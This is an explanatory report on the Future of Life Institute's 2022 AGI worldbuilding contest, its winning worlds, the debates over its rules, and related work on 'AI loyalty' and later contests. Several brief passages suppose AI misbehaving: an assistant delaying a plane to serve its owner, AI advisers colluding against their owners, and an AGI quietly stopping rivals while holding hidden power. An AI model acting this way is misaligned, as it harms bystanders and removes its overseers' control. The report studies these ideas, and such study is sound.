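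| Hall of Mirrors | Quarantine | One AGI and a great deal of narrow AI | In the US, local bodies and a few companies | Very unequally, with state-backed credit for people in debt |
| AI for the People | AI shares human bodies, and no country owns its servers | Shared servers linked to many implants | In the US and the UK, citizens chosen by lot | Basic income from selling data |
| Computing Counsel | AI systems check one another | Many | Individuals, with AI advisers | Basic income that companies lobbied for |

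New institutions appear throughout, from the UN agency in "Core Central" to the citizen committees in "AI for the People", because FLI asked every team to invent one. FLI did not ask for a frightening warning that brings countries together, but one is central to "To Light" and "Peace Through Prophecy", and scares over runaway AI also prompt the safety work in "Core Central". In its description of "Peace Through Prophecy", FLI asked whether governments would act without a dramatic event such as an AI-driven war. The third-prize teams depended much less on such a warning. In "Hall of Mirrors", poor funding and political disputes account for much of the slowdown in AGI.

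AI gives advice in most of the worlds. Governments in "Crossing Points" use AGI to predict the results of policies, the Cores in "Core Central" help to run whole regions, and the people of "Computing Counsel" take advice on almost everything. The teams usually left the final decision to humans, but that is less reassuring when the adviser understands the problem far better than the person deciding. In "Core Central", the Cores' advice gradually moves countries towards a single state.

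"Crossing Points", "AI for the People" and "Computing Counsel" all have a basic income. "To Light" goes further and gives everyone an equal share of future resources. The teams agreed much more about paying people than about where the money would come from. Bornfree's version depends on personal data staying valuable, and Mark L.'s depends on companies miscalculating.

Several teams also made room for people who reject the new world, though opting out usually has drawbacks. "To Light" has low-technology retreats, where it can be fatal. "Computing Counsel" has neo-ascetics, "Crossing Points" has unplugged men, and some groups in "Core Central" want weaker AI systems of their own.

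### Where the worlds contradict one another

The worlds disagree most sharply over whether one powerful AI is safer than many. The "Core Central" team chose a single system because it feared that rival AIs might fight. Mark L.'s team assumed instead that AI systems with different aims will act as checks on each other. Nothing can restrain Core Central if it goes wrong, and the checks in Mark L.'s world disappear if the AI advisers learn to cooperate against their owners. The worlds also move in opposite political directions. Countries in "Core Central" are about to vote on merging into one state, while "Digital Nations" increases the number of communities a person can belong to. CSER called its world a paradox, more centralised in some ways and more decentralised in others.

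The teams differed just as much over how far people should use AGI. In "AI for the People" it is inside people's heads. "Crossing Points" reserves it mainly for governments and large companies, and "Hall of Mirrors" allows almost nobody near it. If Vassar is right that any real contact with AGI would be fatal, none of the other seven worlds is possible. Whitaker would probably see quarantine as the kind of control that damages a digital mind. The two were imagining different kinds of AGI, both covered by the contest's definition. Whitaker's resembles a person, and Vassar's could surpass humans at any task.

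### The early years against events

The stall in "Digital Nations" had not happened by December 2026. Systems descended from the ones Whitaker thought too limited often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI had also solved famous open problems in mathematics. These solutions don't quite pass Whitaker's test, which requires a new theory rather than an answer to an old question, but they are hard to explain as reshuffled training data. The team's other claim, that such systems would lack a humanlike inner life, is still unresolved.

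"Hall of Mirrors" is less accurate on this point, because it makes Siren the only AI capable of important original mathematics even in 2045. Vassar had also expected AI to stay for a long time at roughly the level of C-3PO, the Star Wars robot, superhuman in some ways and well below human in others. Systems that do original mathematics are not necessarily AGI, but they have passed a limit he expected to last for decades. His hope of survival depended on slow progress, so this error makes his forecast bleaker.

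Mark L. also underestimated the pace of change. His timeline had artists turning against AI-generated work a year or two after his interview, but the backlash had already begun when he gave it. He said the backlash was stronger, and ChatGPT more capable, than he had expected.

The "Digital Nations" team did better at anticipating politics. Within months of the contest, Tuvalu, another Pacific island state, announced plans to become a digital nation. Whitaker and Kamande had not known of the plan until FLI told them. Hegde (2024), in *Digital Nations and the Future of the Climate Crisis*, described the project as an effort to preserve the country's land and traditions in digital form, and examined how technology platforms could make it difficult. The fictional Tonga goes further. It wins UN recognition after most of its people have left and becomes a model for communities that never had any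 land.

Talking to animals is still a goal. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Animals are Talking to Each Other. Can AI Help Us Understand Them?* (2026), the Earth Species Project, a non-profit co-founded by Aza Raskin, is using machine learning to decode animal communication. Raskin imagines birds voting and dolphins representing themselves in court, and thinks this is not far off. Bornfree was more cautious about animals' political role, and would have let them testify in court but not make laws.

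## The dispute over the contest's assumptions, and what followed

Readers began arguing about the ground rules as soon as FLI announced the contest in January 2022. Most of the argument was in the comments under the launch post, *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*. Several commenters thought no believable world could follow all seven rules, and one hoped FLI would learn from the exercise to abandon the whole approach.

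### Five years of AGI without an upheaval

One commenter strongly expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a couple of years of AGI. It would bring a technological singularity, a burst of progress so fast that nobody can predict what follows. If so, the world could not still have three familiar great powers five years after AGI. The commenter thought one power would probably dominate by then, and that even a world with several powers would look much stranger than the rules allowed.

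Aguirre replied that FLI wanted a scenario that was "interesting (AGI) but not too interesting". He accepted that the rules were conservative about how much AGI would change, but said a rapid takeoff was not guaranteed. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting site he had co-founded, put the chance of a gap of more than 60 months between AGI and superintelligence at about 20%. He added that superintelligence might not cause a singularity, and that FLI had chosen to change one thing at a time.

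A 20% chance is high enough to make a scenario worth exploring, but it also means the forecasters thought the gap would probably be shorter than the rules required. One reader distrusted the figure, arguing that points on a forecasting site would be worthless after a singularity, so people who expect one have little reason to compete for them. Aguirre answered that most of the site's top forecasters knew the arguments for a fast takeoff.

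Another commenter calculated how the rules could hold. On one definition of a slow takeoff, the world economy doubles over eight years before it first doubles in two. Doubling in eight years takes growth of about 9% a year. If growth reaches 9% halfway through those eight years, and the AI of that moment counts as AGI, four years of the slow doubling remain, followed by the two-year doubling. At least six years therefore pass before the economy can start doubling every six months, which is longer than the five years the contest required.

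The calculation works, but only narrowly. If AGI arrived in 2040, the latest year the rules allowed, the two-year doubling would begin in 2044, and in 2045 the economy would be growing by about 41% a year. The commenter also had to count as AGI a system that had raised growth only to 9%. That is about three times the recent global rate, but machines that met FLI's definition of AGI might raise growth much further.

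Czynski, the contest's harshest critic in the thread, thought even 9% growth would disrupt geopolitics. Czynski expected an AGI able to improve itself to do so within months, probably weeks, and to transform every sector at once. In Czynski's view, the rules therefore described "no takeoff at all" and would fit only very gradual progress, in which many groups make small advances and borrow from one another. Czynski considered this implausible because one company, DeepMind, had made most of the major advances in machine learning. Several companies now build leading models, so that evidence is out of date, but we can't infer from their competition how fast an AGI would improve itself.

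Some readers found the rules less difficult. One who planned to enter called the five-year requirement "kind of trivial" to get around. Yass, the eventual winner, entered because of the doubters.

### Luck and effort

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, had no objection to hopeful stories, but he worried that writers who needed a happy ending would make convenient assumptions about things people can hardly influence. These include the speed of takeoff, the difficulty of alignment and whether smaller accidents give a warning first, and they partly determine whether AGI goes well. Anyone who used the stories as a guide would then be preparing for an easier world than the real one.

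He asked readers to imagine collecting optimistic stories about COVID in January 2020. In those stories, the virus would be less infectious and less deadly, masks and vaccines would work better, and more people would obey lockdowns. A government that based its plans on them might order a lockdown harsh enough to damage the economy but too mild to control the virus.

Kokotajlo advised FLI to have entrants start from a realistic world and describe actions that would steer it somewhere good. He thought the actions could be extremely difficult, since people can still aim for difficult things, but that assuming convenient facts would be cheating. Aguirre agreed that the interesting cases are those where things go well "due to agency rather than luck", and said FLI would consider adjusting the rules. However, when FLI added a note to the launch post on 21 January, it did not tell entrants to justify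 their assumptions about takeoff or alignment. Kokotajlo thought it was even more important to warn the people who would learn from the entries.

Some of the winning worlds fail Kokotajlo's test. "Digital Nations", for example, is safe partly because its AI persons dislike upgrading themselves, which nobody in 2022 could plan on. Wagner returned to the thread after becoming a finalist and said the main way he had made his own world too easy was by writing as if the adoption of prediction markets were effortless and inevitable. He actually considered it a long shot that would take a great deal of work. This is a smaller fault by Kokotajlo's standard, since people can choose to do the work. Wagner hoped his story would inspire them to do it.

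Wagner was also surprised by how gloomy many entries were. Their authors worried about giant companies and the climate but rarely about alignment, and many did not seem to know that it was a hard problem. Kokotajlo had expected authors to choose to make alignment easy in their scenarios, but many apparently assumed it was easy without realising that they had a choice.

### Whether a familiar future is dishonest

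Czynski also objected that the rules made the future look normal, citing "Eutopia is Scary", an essay in which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a truly good future would frighten people from the present. If Yudkowsky is right, a reassuring picture of life after AGI is false. Czynski thought FLI would be lying to the public by promoting one, and would do more harm if it came to believe the picture and based its priorities on it. Kokotajlo also suspected propaganda, if the constraints were as artificial as they looked.

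Wagner, who had no connection with FLI and had not yet entered, defended the contest. He pointed out that it was about 2045, not the final state of civilisation, and that people who had solved alignment might ask their AGI to go slowly so that they could adjust. He also thought that an honest description of a strange but good future has to convey that it is good. Someone could horrify the American founders by telling them that people now sit in front of machines all day and eat packaged food from factories. This would be true, but it would mislead the founders about progress they might well have welcomed.

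He did not think it dishonest to describe an unlikely goal. If AGI has a 70% chance of ending in disaster and a 30% chance of going well, an author may write about the 30%. He thought a story about a 0.001% chance could mislead, such as one about a communist revolution that hurts few people and then works perfectly. But he would think better of that story if its author tried to work out the most peaceful path to a new kind of government. Ambitious start-ups do something similar when they plan to begin with one small rocket and end by colonising Mars.

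This is a good defence of the timelines and written answers, where entrants had to show how their future could come about. It works less well for the short stories and videos, because someone who sees only those learns what the imagined future looks like but not how likely it is.

Wagner did think the contest could become dishonest if the most plausible route to a good 2045 was one that FLI would not want to publish, such as a small secret group at DeepMind controlling AGI. Entrants might then write about governments cooperating, even if they thought this less likely to work. FLI was more tolerant than he feared in at least one case, when it gave a prize to "Hall of Mirrors", in which DeepMind keeps the only AGI.

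Kokotajlo then suggested a way to satisfy the rules. An AGI could hold all the real power but release new technology gradually, and leave many decisions to the US, the EU and China because people still wanted those powers to matter. Wagner replied that this was exactly the kind of work FLI was looking for, and the two largely agreed in the end. The "Core Central" team later read the rules in a similar way.

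Czynski was not persuaded, arguing that if the first AGI did so little, somebody else would soon build another and use it more aggressively. Another commenter answered that a true AGI could stop its rivals without attracting much attention. They disagreed about whether an AI could control the world so discreetly that it still looked familiar. Even if it could, the familiar appearance would hide where power lay, which is close to Czynski's original complaint.

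### The 2019 summit and loyal AI

Aguirre had some experience of unlikely worlds producing useful ideas. In his interview about the contest on the Future of Life Institute podcast, he described a 2019 meeting where 40 to 50 people built a world under similar rules. It took place on 28–31 March at 1440 Multiversity, a retreat centre in California, according to UC Santa Cruz's event listing, *Augmented Intelligence Summit*.

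At the Future of Life Institute's *Augmented Intelligence Summit*, small groups invented a character and imagined a day in that person's life in 2045. They designed systems such as healthcare and education for the same world and combined their ideas into one timeline. Red teams then attacked this imagined world and blue teams defended it over several rounds. FLI kept the stories and the timeline for the 2022 contest but not the attacks, which might have exposed some of the convenient assumptions that worried Kokotajlo.

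Participants had an earlier scenario to start from. The Future of Life Institute's *Introduction to Earth 2045* (2019), a briefing for the summit, describes a world with AGI and American, European and Chinese spheres of influence. The global economy grows by about 10% a year on average and doubles roughly every seven years, a rate close to the slow takeoff that the commenter worked out in 2022. The world also has serious problems, including mass job losses and deadly attacks carried out with AI.

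People in this world use "fiduciary AI assistants", which have a legal duty to act in their owners' interest, as a lawyer must for a client. An assistant would refuse to help its owner commit an obvious crime and would try to talk them out of it, but would not report them. In the briefing's timeline, a major company starts marketing such assistants in 2029, and the EU and the US adopt standards for them in 2032.

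Aguirre said that this idea came from the summit's worldbuilding and led to two published papers. Since the briefing already defines the assistants, the idea probably arose while the organisers were preparing the world, before the group exercises began. Aguirre and Gaia Dempsey, who organised the summit with two others, wrote both papers with the law professor Harry Surden and the psychiatry professor Peter Reiner. They did not mention the summit in the first paper's acknowledgements, so the evidence for the connection is mainly Aguirre's account.

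In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) called an AI system loyal to the extent that its designers minimise conflicts of interest, disclose any that remain and put the user's interests first. An assistant like Alexa may appear to serve its user while it promotes its maker's products. Disclosure alone would not solve this, because people ignore long terms of use and dismiss constant warnings. The paper proposed changing how companies earn money. They could charge a subscription or include the assistant in the price of a phone, and stop profiting from what it recommends. The paper acknowledged that wealthier people might then get more loyal assistants than everyone else, and that lawmakers would struggle to define a user's "best interest".

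A loyal assistant could still harm other people. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher listed as a keynote speaker at the summit, had imagined a man who accidentally books an anniversary dinner with his wife and a dinner with a visiting secretary-general for the same evening. To resolve the conflict, his AI delays the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues replied that a truly loyal assistant would consider other people because its user does. They admitted that this would not restrain a user who cares about nobody else, and suggested giving other people's interests a minimum weight and setting some hard ethical limits.

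The second paper, *AI Loyalty by Design* (Aguirre, Reiner and colleagues, 2021), was written for an Oxford handbook and presented loyalty as a framework for governing AI. Researchers still use this work, and *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) cites both papers. The problem has also become more pressing. According to *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, seven large companies have built their own AI agents into browsers and apps since early 2025. People can use such agents to order groceries or manage their finances. Interest in the subject is not all due to the summit, because the 2020 paper builds on an earlier proposal to regulate technology companies as "information fiduciaries".

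### From worldbuilds to a podcast and a script

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) hoped the 2022 entries would lead to policies and projects, and Yelizarova wanted to share them with storytellers. The main product was "Imagine A World", a podcast series released in September and October 2023, in which Guillaume Riesen interviewed the winners. In the trailer, FLI invited listeners to consider whether they would want to live in each world and, if not, what they would prefer. It added that it was "not endorsing any one idea" and included a similar disclaimer in the notes to one episode.

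The disclaimer made sense because the eight worlds contradict one another, but it left listeners unable to tell which ideas FLI took seriously enough to pursue. The interviews partly provided the warning Kokotajlo had asked for, because several winners explained which parts of their worlds they doubted.

As far as the public record shows, no policy, funded project or film came from a particular entry. FLI came closest to its hopes for film with the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest, which it ran with the Writers Guild of America East and Hollywood, Health & Society, a University of Southern California programme that advises writers and producers. Jones (2022) called it "very much a follow-up initiative to the Worldbuilding Contest" in the *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*. FLI also funded the programme, and its grant page, *University of Southern California*, lists $170,000 for the programme's work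 on nuclear weapons, irresponsible uses of AI and positive visions of the future.

Hollywood, Health & Society asked for television scripts set between 2045 and 2100 in a fair, sustainable world without war. Script Magazine's *Hollywood, Health & Society Announces Contest Call for Script Entries* listed the beneficial use of AI among the required themes and referred writers to the worldbuilding finalists for inspiration. Nearly 100 people or teams entered. In April 2023, Hollywood, Health & Society (2023) awarded the $20,000 grand prize to Oriana Schwindt for the pilot of "Merryville", a murder mystery set in a small Pennsylvania town that has been a model of peace and prosperity for 50 years. The announcement does not connect her script with any of the worldbuilds.

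### Later contests

Aguirre had told the forum that the contest was the first step in a larger programme with other sets of constraints, some "more radically transformative". Blue Sky's rules were different, but they were looser about AI rather than more radical. FLI does not appear to have held another worldbuilding contest of its own about life after AGI.

Entrants to the Future of Life Institute's next large creative contest, *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), had to explain what superintelligence is and how it might threaten humanity. The judges cared most about how well an entry conveyed the risks. FLI received more than 180 submissions. It had planned five $10,000 prizes but added a $20,000 grand prize for "Writing Doom", a short film by Suzy Shepherd. In the film, television writers try to make a superintelligent AI the villain of their next season and have to work out how it would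 behave.

In 2025, FLI offered more than $100,000 for work based on *Keep the Future Human*, an essay in which Aguirre argues against building AGI and superintelligence. Entrants could still write hopefully, according to Keep The Future Human's *Creative Contest*. The suggestions included a story about someone in 2050 looking back on how humanity came to flourish, and the judges could give a special prize for a positive vision. FLI's *Wrapping up 2025* describes a board game in which two players cooperate to contain an AGI, and a simulation in which the player makes seven decisions as an AI policy chief.

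The 2025 contest promoted an argument for not building AGI, which entrants in the 2022 contest had been required to take for granted. FLI wanted people to oppose AGI by 2025, though in 2022 it had worried about turning them against a technology.

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes beneficial technology, stayed closer to the original format. It had long-standing links with FLI. Its researcher Allison Duettmann was due to run the war game at the 2019 summit, and its *Existential Hope Podcast* interviewed Aguirre and Yelizarova about the 2022 contest. Foresight Institute's *XHope TAI Institutions Hackathon* (2024) describes a two-day event that the two organisations held in San Francisco in February 2024 to design institutions that could steer very powerful AI.

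Foresight also ran its own contest for worlds set in 2045, as part of its Existential Hope project. Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Worldbuilding* describes the top three entries. In the winner, "Cities of Orare", AI-powered prediction markets spread across Africa and beyond and improve policy-making. Wagner's entry had used prediction markets for much the same purpose, but Foresight does not say that the winners knew of it. In the runner-up, "Rising Choir", every household has a humanoid robot. In the third-placed "FloraTech", a network of AI agents with limited abilities and strict ethical constraints helps communities to produce what they need locally.

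FLI later created a free online course with Foresight Institute, which introduces it in *Worldbuilding for a Hopeful AI Future*. Aguirre is among the guest lecturers. Foresight then required anyone entering its 2026 AI Futures Challenge to take the course. According to Existential Hope's *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course*, entrants had until 30 June to submit a world and could use AI tools. They competed for $10,000, with $5,000 for the best world and five prizes of $1,000 for strengths such as the best institution or the best visuals. Foresight planned to announce the winners in mid-July.

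The judges were to look for imagination, coherence, hopefulness and ambition "grounded in reality", meaning that a reader should be able to trace a path from the present to the imagined world. The published rules do not require AGI or a particular balance of power, which removes the conflict that Czynski saw between AGI and a familiar world. In one world in the course's gallery, "Promptopia 2035", AI consists mainly of tools that carry out complex tasks. The rules do less to address Kokotajlo's objection, because entrants can still decide for themselves how hard alignment will be.
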